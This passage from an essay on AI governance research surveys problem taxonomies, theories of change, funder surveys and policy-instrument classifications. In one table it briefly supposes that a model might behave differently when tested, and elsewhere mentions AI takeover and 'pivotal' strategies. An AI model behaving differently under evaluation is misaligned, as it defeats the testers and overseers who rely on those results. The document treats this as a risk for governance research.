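Reuel and colleagues list 101 example research questions and index the problem areas by expertise, so a cryptographer or a hardware engineer can go straight to the problems that need their skills. Neither Dafoe's agenda nor Maas's review includes an index like this.

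### Finding a chip

The cell for verification and compute contains two problem areas, one of which is verifying where a chip is. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips, but Reuel and colleagues describe smuggling them as straightforward. Once a chip has left the country, the authorities have no technical way to know where it is or who owns it. A solution would also let cloud customers check that a provider was processing their data in a country whose laws allowed it.

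One approach is to time messages between the chip and a network of trusted servers. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from a server. A slow reply is much less informative, because the operator could have delayed it.

Other methods would check that thousands of chips are still together in one data centre and that nobody has resold any of them. An inspector could set a computational puzzle that only a large group of chips in one place could finish in time, or the chips could confirm their identities to each other. These checks would be unreliable if one chip could impersonate another, so the cell includes a second open problem, designing chip identities that are hard to fake. Manufacturers might engrave an identifier on each chip or use the tiny random differences between chips as fingerprints, but the security and cost of both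 methods are uncertain.

Solving this problem wouldn't be enough, as the assessment entry in the compute column shows. There, Reuel and colleagues ask which chip specifications matter for AI. They cite NVIDIA's A800, which complied with the American export rules of October 2022 but could still perform complex AI tasks. It was a top seller in China until the US updated the rules a year later. Perfect location checks on restricted chips would not have caught the A800, because exporting it was legal.

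### What a grid adds to a list

A list can reveal gaps too. Maas sometimes names an issue without citing a source, and explains that this means he hasn't found much work on it or has missed it. In his section on the AI supply chain, he cites no source for the future shape of the deployment market, although he does for the entries around it. But he could mark this gap only because he had already thought of the topic.

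A grid is more systematic than a list. Someone who adds "verification" as a row has to consider what it would mean to verify data, compute, models and deployment, including combinations that might not have occurred to them. An empty cell in the grid is also easier to notice than an item missing from a list.

Every cell of the grid in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* contains unsolved problems, whereas the cells of an evidence map contain finished studies. The security row has ten problem areas and the access row has five, which could mean that security needs more work or that the paper divides it more finely.

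The main drawback of a grid is that some combinations may mean little. In the access row, outsiders mostly need to examine something that a developer controls, such as a dataset, a model or user logs. Under compute, "access" means supplying processors to academic researchers, which raises problems such as fair allocation and compatible software. This cell is full partly because the word "access" is broad, and the definition leaves some room for this use, since one purpose of access is to distribute AI's benefits fairly. But supplying processors has little in common with giving an auditor access to a model, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that public computing schemes depend mainly on raising money.

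"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" does not divide operationalization and ecosystem monitoring by target, which avoids eight more awkward cells. This is probably the right choice, because it is hard to say how operationalizing "data" would differ from setting standards for models trained on that data.

Even a well-made grid shows gaps only within its own rows and columns. Reuel and colleagues considered organisational processes as a possible target, since regulators might want to govern how a company makes decisions, but left them out because the problems are mostly non-technical. A reader looking for work on safety committees or whistleblowing would therefore find no empty cell marking the omission.

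Some topics also appear in several places. Workload classification, or working out whether a cluster of chips is training an AI model or doing something else, comes under assessment. It also appears as a way to detect misuse of public computing resources and as a way for a data centre to show that its work is unrelated to AI. Chip smuggling comes under both verification and supply chain mapping. Anyone counting projects by cell would need a rule for these overlaps.

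### How Reuel and colleagues chose their categories

The taxonomy began as a list of candidate capacities and open problems. To draw it up, the group searched two databases of academic papers for work on technical AI governance, but found no matching titles or abstracts. They then widened the search to AI governance in general and compared existing regulatory aims with what the technology could do. Next, they asked a focus group of five experts to criticize the draft. The experts' feedback, which drew on an earlier classification by Bommasani and colleagues, led the group to add the targets as a second axis. The group doesn't report whether this axis uncovered problems the list had missed. Reporting that would have helped show whether grids are useful.

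Over 30 researchers and practitioners then took part in more rounds of interviews and focus groups, discussing whether the categories were distinct and whether together they covered the main issues. The group also ran a new literature search for each capacity. The published version still describes the capacities as "neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive".

Finally, the group compared the taxonomy with eight earlier classifications of governance problems and AI risks, including Dafoe's clusters. They report that every major challenge with a possible technical component fit somewhere in the grid. This is decent evidence of breadth, but broad categories make this test easier to pass. They describe no trial in which people sorted the same problems independently and compared the results. Many of the categories' reviewers were also co-authors, including Nicolas Moës, who had helped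 make the seventeen-activity map.

Reuel and colleagues write that there is "no single 'correct' AI governance taxonomy" and that a taxonomy is valuable if its organising principles reveal new insights or gaps. They say their own reflects the perspectives of particular experts and that there is no ground truth to test it against. They also do not assume that every problem in the grid should be solved for use in one system of rules. For example, wide access to a model can conflict with its security, and hardware that monitors chips could let governments spy on legitimate users.

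### Compute problems in 2026

Reuel and colleagues wrote partly for research funders, and recommended that governments and funding bodies issue open calls for technical governance research. A call for work on a particular cell of the taxonomy's grid, or a fellowship organised by capacity, would be better evidence of the taxonomy's influence than a citation in another paper. Later work on the same problems does not by itself show influence, because researchers could have chosen those problems without the grid.

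*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) covers much of the compute column. It sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It shares a category name with the 2024 grid but groups the work differently.

Workload classification was still only partly solved. Classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Ansari takes that result from earlier work by Heim and colleagues, so it doesn't show progress since 2024. The test assumed cooperative customers, and nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against developers who disguised their training runs. The 2024 paper had already listed this weakness as an open problem.

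The legal reason for classifying workloads had changed in the meantime. Reuel and colleagues pointed to an American executive order that required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Classification still matters in the European Union, where developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have extra duties. According to Ansari, none of the EU, the US or Britain had an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers reported. American export controls likewise depended on verifying who was using a chip after its sale, but provided no way to do it.

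Ansari rated the feasibility of each mechanism, whereas Reuel and colleagues made no claims about whether the problems in their grid could be solved. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of the literature, though Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Ansari rated the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, as the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip meters, and that the meters would take another four years to spread widely enough. Chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few companies for that long. A funder who wanted those meters would therefore have to start well before any treaty required them.

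## Intermediate goals and theories of change

Whether a funder should want on-chip meters depends on what the funder expects them to lead to. A funder who hopes for a treaty between rival powers may badly need them, while one who expects AI companies to restrain themselves may have little use for them. A grid of technical problems can't settle the question because it doesn't explain how solving a problem would make anyone safer. Theories of change are meant to explain this.

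### Working backwards from a result

The method comes from the evaluation of social programmes. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss wrote about American initiatives to reduce poverty among children and families. Evaluators had measured the results of such programmes for decades but had rarely tested the assumptions behind them. She proposed that they set out a programme's theory in as much detail as possible, then collect data on each step to see where the theory failed.

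Weiss's example is job training for disadvantaged young people. The sponsors assume that these people are out of work because they lack skills and good work habits. Weiss breaks the programme's theory into fifteen smaller assumptions, including that news of the training reaches the right people, that they attend, that jobs with adequate pay exist, that employers hire the graduates, and that the graduates stay. Any of these can be false, which helps to explain why even the best programmes raised employment by only perhaps 5 to 10 percent. The sponsors may also be wrong about the cause of the unemployment, and if it is a shortage of entry-level jobs, even a perfectly run course won't do much.

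A planner who uses the method before starting work usually begins with the intended result and asks what would have to be true just before it. The planner then repeats the question for each precondition until the chain reaches something the organisation can do. For each link, the planner writes down an assumption and an indicator, which is an observation that would show whether the step has happened. Working backwards matters because someone who starts from a favourite activity can nearly always find a path from it to a good outcome.

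A logic model is similar to a theory of change but doesn't have to explain why each step leads to the next. For a job-training programme, it would list in order the inputs (trainers and money), activities (forty classes), outputs (300 graduates) and outcomes (higher employment). The list could be accurate without explaining why the graduates would get jobs. In practice people use the two terms loosely, and a logic model that states the assumption behind each step is close to a theory of change.

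*Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, a commentary on Weiss's later work, describes a related distinction between implementation theory and program theory. Suppose that staff deliver a programme correctly and it gets good results, but through a different mechanism from the one its designers expected. The program theory was wrong, even though the implementation theory was right. A logic model might never show this, because all the planned activities and outcomes would have occurred.

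### A worked example with five links

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded third-party evaluators, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Suppose the goal is to stop a developer from deploying a model that would do serious harm. For that to happen, the developer's leaders must delay or change the model. Before that, someone must find the danger and tell them plainly about it, and the people looking for it must see the right systems. The chain below is an illustration, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for its pledge.

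| Link | Assumption | Possible disproof |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer admits evaluators, and they see the systems that matter | Access covers the most capable internal models, not only those close to release | An accident involves a model that the evaluators had never heard of |
| 2. They see the systems, and find serious dangers | Tests can expose a danger even if a model behaves differently when tested | A danger appears in use after the evaluators had tested for it and found nothing |
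| 3. They find a danger, and report it candidly | Evaluators do not fear losing access or future work | The company softens a draft report, or drops an evaluator who brought bad news |
| 4. They report it, and the leaders act | The leaders will accept a delay even when a rival is about to release a model | The model goes into use on the original date with the problem unsolved |
| 5. The leaders act, and less harm follows | The fix works, and no rival releases something equally dangerous | A rival releases a similar model within weeks, without the fix |

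A good indicator for the first link would be the share of internal models that evaluators examined before staff began to use them. The number of evaluators with a desk in the building is easier to count, but it only shows that the developer has carried out the activity. For the fourth link, the indicator might be the number of findings that changed a release date or a safeguard. A count of zero would be ambiguous, because the models might have been safe. The developer could learn more by planting a known flaw in a test model and checking whether the evaluators found it and whether anyone acted on their report.

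Suppose each of the five links has a 70% chance of holding. If the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For the whole chain to have a 50% chance of holding, each link would need a chance of about 87%.

The links probably aren't independent, though. A company whose leaders want to hear bad news is likely to give better access, tolerate blunter reports and act on them. If each link has a 90% chance of holding at half of all developers, which are like this, and a 50% chance at the other half, the average for each link is still 70%, but the chance of a complete chain rises to about 31%. Dependence can also lower that chance. For example, evaluators with very deep access might have to accept strict confidentiality terms, which would make candid reports less likely.

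Multiplying the 70% estimates is valid even if the links aren't independent, as long as each is the chance that a link holds given that all the earlier ones have held. People who put numbers on such chains should say whether their estimates are conditional in this way. The 17% would be only the chance that this particular route works. Developers might also take more care just because outsiders are watching, even if the outsiders never find anything.

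### Goals that might not help

In Weiss's example, nobody doubted that a young person with a steady job was better off, but people in AI governance often can't tell whether reaching a goal would help at all.

Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, described this problem from a funder's side. He led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, which had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in the area. Few people shared its concern for the very long term. It was willing to fund those who didn't, but to do so it had to know which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce extreme AI risk" and less specific than a particular intervention. For example, making AI chips harder to smuggle would be an intermediate goal, while paying one laboratory to build a location-checking prototype would be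 an intervention.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with experienced people, and reported very little consensus on which ones would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, partly because more people had been in the field long enough to have views. He also found it hard to commission research that would settle these questions, since a researcher's approach usually depends on whether they are thinking about the very long term.

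Open Philanthropy therefore concentrated on research into the goals themselves, on the few goals it considered clearly good, and on training people. Muehlhauser similarly suggested that individuals build skills and credibility now and use them in an "AI crunch time", when people in governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He guessed that such a period, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. The advice makes sense under deep uncertainty, but the width of that range is a problem, because someone who plans for 2045 will still be building credibility if the period begins in 2025.

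In 2020, Dafoe had made a more positive case for the same kind of investment. In what he called the product model, research is valuable because it produces written answers to specific questions, as vaccine research produces a vaccine. In the field-building model, research is valuable mostly because it also helps people understand the subject, connects them with each other, builds reputations that lead others to listen to them, and makes it easier for newcomers to enter the field. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from these other benefits.

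His main example was international control of AI. He expected any detailed plan written years in advance to fail, because too much depends on circumstances. After the Second World War, efforts to control nuclear weapons depended on relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, technical details, and the personalities of a few officials. People who had thought hard about the problem could still have helped if they were ready to adapt and the decision-makers trusted them.

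The 80% is Dafoe's judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. The field-building model is also harder to disprove than the product model, because supporters of a project that gives no useful answer can always say that it trained someone. They would have a better case if they could show where those people went and which decisions they influenced. Dafoe accepted that the product model fits better once a problem becomes clear and urgent and needs a written solution. For example, someone who has to work out how auditors should apply Illinois' audit law next year needs an answer more than a network. He also thought that even under the field-building model, researchers may do best to aim for good answers, much as governments award science grants on merit while hoping for wider benefits.

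### A survey of 53 goals

Open Philanthropy commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to find out what people in the field believed. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 of them responded, or 47%. The respondents answered questions on five matters:

- the main high-level plan they would propose for managing very powerful AI well
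- how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals
- what other goals they would suggest
- how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was
- when they expected "transformative" AI, usually taken to mean AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did

Rethink Priorities left the results out of its public announcement and gave readers access to a folder on request. When a commenter asked why, a team member said the report explained the reasons in a section called "About sharing information from this report". The team approved every request, usually within a day, and later opened the folder to anyone with the link. The team member said this was partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed, and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual shares. The sharing policy still applies to everyone who opens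 the folder.

Michael Aird, who helped run the survey, discussed many of the results on the Hear This Idea podcast, in *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023). Respondents' favorite goals included securing and monitoring large clusters of AI chips, convincing more people at leading AI companies that advanced AI poses massive threats, and increasing American or British government spending on security features in chips. They were also keen on improving coordination between companies and reducing the odds of war between great powers. One of the goals they disliked was increasing government spending on general AI research and development.

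Respondents also proposed supporting third-party auditors, slowing progress in AI capabilities, and helping policymakers make better decisions. Aird found these suggestions vaguer than the goals on the list. The team had left field-building off the list, partly because it was so obviously important. The 53 goals therefore omit most of what Dafoe considered valuable.

The wording of the funding question also affects what the scores mean. Respondents had to imagine Open Philanthropy spending $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years. Aird thought they would picture a fairly careful funder and might worry much more if other people pursued the same goal, so a high score is weak support for a careless campaign with the same aim.

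Respondents scored each goal from −3 to +3. Aird recalled a standard deviation of 1.3, which he took to mean "an okay amount of consensus", although his impression was that people in the field disagreed quite a bit. That spread is consistent with both views. If a goal averaged +1, "a little excited", and the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about one respondent in eight would have scored it below neutral. That could mean about thirteen of the 107 respondents thought a good funder would do harm by paying for the goal, a more serious disagreement than the same share would indicate on most topics.

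The respondents also rated how likely they were to change their minds after more research or debate, and their average answer was near the middle of the scale. Aird concluded that researchers should work out how to achieve the goals people agreed were good, and that someone should interview the respondents or arrange a debate to find out why they were divided on others.

In another survey, experts seemed to agree much more. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety and governance practices that leading companies might adopt. All but one of the practices had majority support. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to agree that a company should allow outside audits than on where a funder should spend $25 million. Still, people may find it easier to agree on precautions than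 on strategy.

A one-round survey can show that people disagree without showing why. In a Delphi study, experts answer, see how the group responded and then answer again. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a two-round version to study tensions over the future of AI governance among European policymakers, researchers and campaigners. A second round could also have been useful for the 53 goals.

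### Theories of victory

Rethink Priorities called the high-level plan in its first question a "theory of victory". Aird described five that had support in the field:

- An international system of treaties and institutions monitors AI development and prevents unsafe work, somewhat as existing institutions do for nuclear weapons.
- The United States, probably with allies, uses its power to do the same.
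- The leading AI companies put safety first and coordinate with each other. Their best practices become industry standards and perhaps later law.
- One company builds an AI system that is safe and just powerful enough to help end the period of greatest danger.
- Humanity muddles through with many overlapping safeguards, none of them sufficient alone.

All five also depend on a lot of technical research into making AI systems do what their operators want.

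Aird suggests dividing one's attention between several theories of victory and working out which intermediate goals would help or harm each one before choosing concrete actions. The share a theory gets should depend on how much extra effort would help, so a plan that will probably work without assistance may deserve little attention. He also recommends using "threat models", which are stories of how things go wrong. A planner looks for places to interrupt the chain of events in a threat model and to strengthen it in a theory of victory.

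*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* notes that people have written much more about threat models than about theories of victory. It proposes that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and describe a success that can last. The final criterion would be hard for the fourth plan on Aird's list to meet, because ending an emergency doesn't settle who controls the AI system afterwards.

### Maas's perspectives

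*Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022) classifies whole outlooks on AI governance. Each outlook combines assumptions about the technology and politics with a theory of victory, historical analogies and recommended actions. The table shortens Maas's slogans for these outlooks, which he called oversimplified. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as people at nearly everything.

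| Perspective | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | Do research first, because nobody knows enough to act safely |
| Pivotal Engineering | Get the first AGI right at the first attempt, then take a decisive step against unsafe systems |
| Prosaic Engineering | Improve safety methods on existing systems and spread them |
| Partisan | Help one champion get there first, safely or with good values |
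| Coalitional | Support a joint programme that avoids a race and shares the benefits |
| Anticipatory | Make policy now with future transformative AI explicitly in mind |
| Path-setting | Make policy for today's AI that sets good precedents |
| Adaptation-enabling | Keep new institutions flexible so that they can adjust later |
| Network-building | Build an influential community that can advise at a crucial time |
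| Environment-shaping | Improve institutions, norms and tools so that later decisions go better |
| Containing | Delay transformative AI or prevent it |
| System-changing | Change the world fundamentally first, since nothing else will work |
| Skeptical | Wait and see |
| Prioritarian | Work on other existential risks first |

A fifteenth row, "Perspective X", is a placeholder for a perspective Maas hadn't thought of. More taxonomies would benefit from a row like this. Maas's table also includes people who think the whole project is a mistake, most of whom a survey of AI risk specialists would miss.

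One commenter identified with ten of the perspectives and argued that the field should pursue more or less all of them as opportunities arise. Maas agreed that the word "perspective" wrongly suggested that people had to pick one, and that a mixture was probably best for now. But he pointed out that some perspectives conflict. People with an Anticipatory view want to talk to policymakers explicitly about AGI, while some Network-builders and Pivotal Engineers would prefer to avoid the subject. Backing every perspective also makes less sense as people become more confident about the future.

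Maas's tentative preferences illustrate this. By default he favoured a mixture of six perspectives, mostly ones that produce information or keep options open. If transformative AI were very close and the chances of making it safe were reasonably good, he would switch to Anticipatory and Pivotal Engineering work. If those chances were very low, he would switch to Containing. Another commenter suggested listing the evidence that should change a reader's mind about each perspective, which would serve the same purpose as the column of disproofs in a theory of change. Maas promised to add this to his table.

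Maas also distinguishes strategic clarity, consensus and coherence. People have clarity when they have a well-founded plan, consensus when nearly everyone shares that plan, and coherence as long as their plans don't wreck one another. Coherence requires the least from people who disagree, and a map of perspectives can contribute to it directly by showing them where their plans are likely to conflict.

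### Allies with incompatible reasons

People with different goals can support the same technology for checking where AI chips are. Someone who wants an international treaty needs a way for rivals to confirm that nobody is cheating, while someone who wants the United States to stay ahead needs a way to catch smugglers who supply China. Aird counts this kind of overlap as a point in favour of research on tracking chips, since the same work could serve both plans.

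People who want a treaty with China and people who want an American lead could both sign a letter in favour of "chip security", then oppose each other's bills because they disagree about its design. A treaty would only work if China trusted the checks, so American chips might have to be open to inspection on equal terms. Someone who wants an American lead would keep the data in Washington and might refuse any inspection of American data centres.

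Weiss describes a small version of this problem. A preschool teacher believes in giving children unconditional affection, while her supervisor wants them to show that they know numbers and colours before they receive approval. At worst, their efforts cancel out. Weiss expected that people who discussed their theories would reach agreement, but Muehlhauser's hundreds of hours of conversation are a reason to expect less agreement in AI governance. People can still learn from such discussions which of their allies will leave and when.

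A goal can also help one plan and hurt another. Aird's example is the American chip export controls of October 2022, which probably helped the plan for American leadership by keeping more AI development in the United States and allied countries. They probably hurt the plan for an international system by raising tension, although he noted that they might also give the United States leverage to bring China into an agreement. Greater government awareness of AI risk could likewise support a treaty but undermine self-regulation by companies, if officials impose rigid rules before anyone knows what works.

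The worked example has the same weakness. Embedded evaluators would be central to a plan that relies on responsible companies, but in a plan that depends on one company keeping a powerful system secret, each outsider with access increases the risk of a leak.

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, written by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes nine visions of how the world could avoid AI takeover, war over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group, and systematically compares which policy objectives serve each. Better cybersecurity at AI companies looks desirable under almost all of them. A larger American lead over China looks less valuable under visions meant to preserve a balance of power between countries. The paper also identifies "cruxes", factual uncertainties that help determine which vision a person should prefer, such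 as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* reaches a similar conclusion after comparing three strategies: cooperative development, strategic advantage for one side, and a global moratorium. Cooperative development works best when there is plenty of time and AI is fairly easy to make safe. Seeking an advantage becomes more attractive when time is short or international cooperation looks unlikely.

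This partly solves Muehlhauser's problem, because funders can support goals that look good under most theories without deciding between the theories. But these goals tend to be uncontroversial, and they may leave out some of the most important decisions, such as whether to slow AI down. A goal that looks good under many theories also isn't necessarily neglected. Aird thought reducing great-power conflict was fairly reliably good but probably a poor use of extra effort, since many people already work on it and success is hard.

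Delaney and colleagues compare plans for the world. Explaining how one organisation's work would help a plan succeed is a different task, and AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing* comes closer to it because it lists what else its auditing plan needs to work. For a full theory of change, AVERI would also have to say what evidence would show that one of these preconditions had failed, and what it would do then.

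### Objections to the method

The 17% in the worked example is less exact than it looks, because it comes from five invented numbers and depends on how finely the planner divides the chain. Splitting each link in two and keeping 70% for every part would give under 3%, with no new information. Aird accepts that nobody will fill in every number in his scheme and that the results wouldn't be very reliable, but he thinks the exercise can still give a rough ranking of what to do next. Delaney and colleagues instead colour their visions red, yellow or green for feasibility and risk, and they label these ratings subjective. For a planner, finding the weakest link in a chain is usually more useful than estimating its overall probability, and people can often identify that link without agreeing on any percentage.

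A more damaging complaint is that organisations draw these diagrams to please funders. Researchers have a reason to do so because, as Dafoe observed, grant applicants benefit from a compelling and concrete story about what their research will achieve. Rogers, in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, reviewed the method ten years after an influential chapter by Weiss and found that evaluators commonly used programme theory, but often simplistically. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, examined six published evaluations presented as theory-based and found that some did not make clear how their data related to the programme's theory.

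The method was useful in some of those six cases. At least one evaluation found that parts of a programme were unnecessary, which is valuable for a funder to know, because someone had gone back and compared the theory with what happened. A funder who wants a theory of change to be more than a diagram can ask the grantee to state in advance what would disprove it, and set aside money for someone else to look for that evidence.

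Events can also make a plan outdated. Rethink Priorities closed its survey shortly before ChatGPT became widely known. A member of the team later wrote that readers might notice some odd omissions because so much had changed, including what governments were willing to consider. By then the survey's rankings were a poor guide to where money should go, but he still thought the survey worked as a second-level introduction to the field, and two training programmes had put it on their reading lists.

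Dafoe answers this objection with Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". Aird gives the more practical answer that some work can wait until the situation is clearer, because many people could do it quickly at the end, but a treaty needs years of preparation. He thought a treaty was less likely to succeed than action by companies, but he still wanted some people to start working on one, knowing they might have to abandon it four years later. This policy is sound only if they decide beforehand what would make them stop.

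## Classifying the instruments of policy

A planner who has chosen a goal still needs a tool that could achieve it. Someone who wants developers to test their models could propose a law, a subsidy for testing, or free software that makes testing easy. Governments faced such choices long before AI, and political scientists have spent decades classifying the options. Capano and Engeli (2022), in *Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research*, list Christopher Hood's and Evert Vedung's schemes among the five that public policy researchers cite most.

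### What a government has, and how hard it pushes

Hood (1983), in *Tools of Government*, sorts instruments by the resource that a government draws on. The definitions here follow IPPA's *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), from an association of policy researchers:

- *nodality*, or information, which a government has because it sits at the centre of social and information networks
- *authority*, the legal or official power to command or forbid
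- *treasure*, meaning money and anything the government can exchange like money
- *organisation*, the people, skills and property that the government controls directly

A government can use each resource to influence society, through "effectors", or to gather information about it, through "detectors". For example, it can use its authority to ban a product or to require the product's maker to report accidents. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* calls the scheme "cybernetic" because the government, like a thermostat, both acts on its environment and draws information from it.

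Each resource also has a different limit. Gestiopolis' *Government as a toolkit*, a short summary of Hood's ideas, gives these limits as credibility for information, legal standing for authority, solvency for treasure and capacity for organisation. Hood's scheme therefore helps identify what a government would need before it could use an instrument. For example, a ministry with a large budget and no engineers can pay for model tests but can't run them itself.

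In *Carrots, Sticks, and Sermons* (1998), which he edited with Marie-Louise Bemelmans-Videc and Ray Rist, Vedung sorts policy instruments by how coercive they are. Regulation, the stick, requires or forbids actions. Economic means, the carrot, make an action cheaper or more expensive but leave people free to choose. Information, the sermon, is meant to persuade people. Capano and Engeli explain that coercion also varies within each class. A prohibition is more coercive than a licence, and funding that depends on performance is more coercive than a plain subsidy.

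Vedung had worked on evaluations of energy and environmental policy in Scandinavia, and he designed the scheme for evaluators. *Carrots, Sticks, and Sermons – the Triad and the Book*, a later article about the book, explains that an evaluation is more useful when the evaluator treats the programme as an example of a more general type. Someone studying a campaign to persuade companies to test their AI systems could learn from campaigns to persuade households to save energy. The scheme is also a quick guide to how much resistance a proposal might meet, since people usually object more to commands than to advice.

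Each scheme omits a distinction that the other makes. Hood puts mild and harsh commands in the same class because both use authority. Vedung has no class for instruments that governments use only to gather information.

### Four instruments, sorted twice

Neither scheme was designed with AI in mind, so the placements below involve some judgement.

| Instrument | Hood's resource | Vedung's class |
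|---|---|---|
| The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | Authority | Regulation |
| Singapore's free testing toolkits | Information and organisation | Information, with an element of economic means |
| Public research grants | Treasure | Economic means |
| The UK AI Security Institute's model evaluations | Organisation and information | Information when the Institute shares its findings; no class for the testing |

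Neither scheme classes the fine as a financial instrument, although it involves money. The Commission needs legal power to impose it and spends none of its own treasure. Vedung treats sanctions as regulation but a tariff as an economic instrument. Unlike a tariff, a fine is a penalty for breaking a rule. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a rich company could accept occasional fines as a cost of business. Schneider and Ingram, whose scheme is another of the five that Capano and Engeli compare, class sanctions as incentives, since people comply to avoid them.

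Singapore's toolkits are harder to classify. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, AI Verify and Project Moonshot, as open-source resources that anyone can adopt. By releasing them, the government spreads knowledge of how to test AI systems, which is a use of information, but building and maintaining the software also takes organisation. Under Vedung's scheme the toolkits are mostly a sermon, though free software also saves its users money.

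Singapore has since added other instruments alongside the toolkits. A "sandbox" matches companies with outside testers who look for specific problems, such as discrimination in hiring. Strong demand led the government to start a programme to accredit the testers. Accreditation relies on authority, because its value comes from official recognition, so classifying the whole effort as "information" would miss how it has changed.

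Research grants are easy to classify, but they can serve different purposes. A ministry that pays a university to train more safety researchers is using money as an effector, while one that pays a university to find out what current models can do is using money as a detector. Vedung's scheme puts both grants in the same category.

The UK AI Security Institute employs people to test advanced models. The tests measure, among other things, how much a model adds to what a user could already do and how well its safeguards hold. In Hood's terms, this testing uses organisation as a detector. When the Institute publishes its findings, it uses information as an effector. Companies choose which models to submit, and the Institute has no statutory mandate. If Parliament gave it the power to demand access, its staff could run the same tests, but the instrument would use authority, and Vedung would call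 it regulation.

Mixed cases like these are common, and critics draw different lessons from them. In *Beyond Good and Evil in Policy Implementation*, Howlett thinks that metaphors such as carrots and sticks encourage blunt thinking about instruments, and he wants governments to consider more options and pay more attention to context. Capano and Engeli complain of a "Tower of Babel", in which similar labels cover different things and, after 40 years of debate, researchers have no agreed way to choose a scheme. Lester Salamon, whose work they review, didn't think the variety was a problem, because different classifications highlight different features of a tool. He proposed rating each instrument on several dimensions, including how directly the government delivers it and how visible it is in budgets.

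Salamon's view fits the four AI instruments well. Hood's scheme is useful for asking whether a small country could copy the UK Institute, which depends mainly on whether the country could hire the staff. Vedung's is more useful for predicting whether AI companies would oppose the proposal.

### From countries to clauses

Hood and Vedung classify kinds of instruments, but finding out which ones a particular country has requires an inventory. The most obvious place to start is the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, a database sorted by jurisdiction. Tanner and colleagues put its coverage at more than 80 countries, and Josephine Schwab and colleagues counted 89 state profiles when they wrote *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A separate OECD catalogue covers standards, benchmarks and testing tools, most of them from outside government.

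Schwab and colleagues used the Navigator for an initial overview but found it too coarse for their question. Inventories of this kind often record which instruments a country has and whether they are in force, but not what duties those instruments impose, who has to fulfil them, or what legal force they have, although AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, records more about what each document covers. Schwab and colleagues therefore went back to the original legal texts and built a codebook, a list of fields and permitted answers that every researcher uses to record what they find.

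The codebook sorts instruments into four tiers.

| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Hard law | Statutes, treaty obligations, and rules that have the force of law |
| Soft law | Regulators' guidance, codes of practice, ministerial notices, some executive orders and decrees |
| Strategy scaffold | National strategies, action plans and white papers |
| Non-binding | Bills that have not passed, policy papers and reviews |

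The tier depends on formal legal status, not practical effect. A document's name does not always indicate its tier. For example, "executive orders and decrees" is a subtype of soft law, but Korea's Enforcement Decree counts as hard law because the government made it under a statute.

The researchers also coded individual provisions within each instrument, usually with one record for each relevant section. Kenya's AI bill, which would require AI providers to assess serious risks, shows why this helps. The provision is coded as a "must" that applies to providers, but the bill is coded as non-binding because parliament hasn't passed it. A reader needs both the wording and the instrument's tier to see that the bill is demanding but not in force.

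The provision records cover four areas: assessment of systemic risks, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the means of detecting breaches, and reports of serious incidents. The team recorded 382 provisions and 205 "confirmed absences". It recorded an absence only after a set search of a jurisdiction's laws, guidance and strategies found nothing in that area. Confirmed absences partly solve the problem of blank cells, because readers can distinguish areas where the researchers found nothing from areas where nobody looked, but they don't show that the missing provisions are needed.

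This map would classify the four instruments from the previous table quite differently. The Commission's fining power falls under hard law. Singapore's "Starter Kit" for testing AI applications and the UK Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards are both non-binding, even though the first mainly gives companies a method and the second comes from a body that tests models itself. Research grants would hardly appear, because the map focuses on reducing risk. It includes funding only in special cases, such as the European Commission's commitment to pay for an EU capacity to evaluate AI by 2027.

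Sorting by legal form is more objective than sorting by resource or coercion, but it isn't automatic. Schwab and colleagues count a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts as hard law in their main text, where it supports several of their findings, but label it soft law in their list of sources. The study is a working paper, so they may correct the slip. However, only twenty instruments in the sample are hard law, so moving even one changes the totals noticeably.

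### A stack, a map, and anchors and hooks

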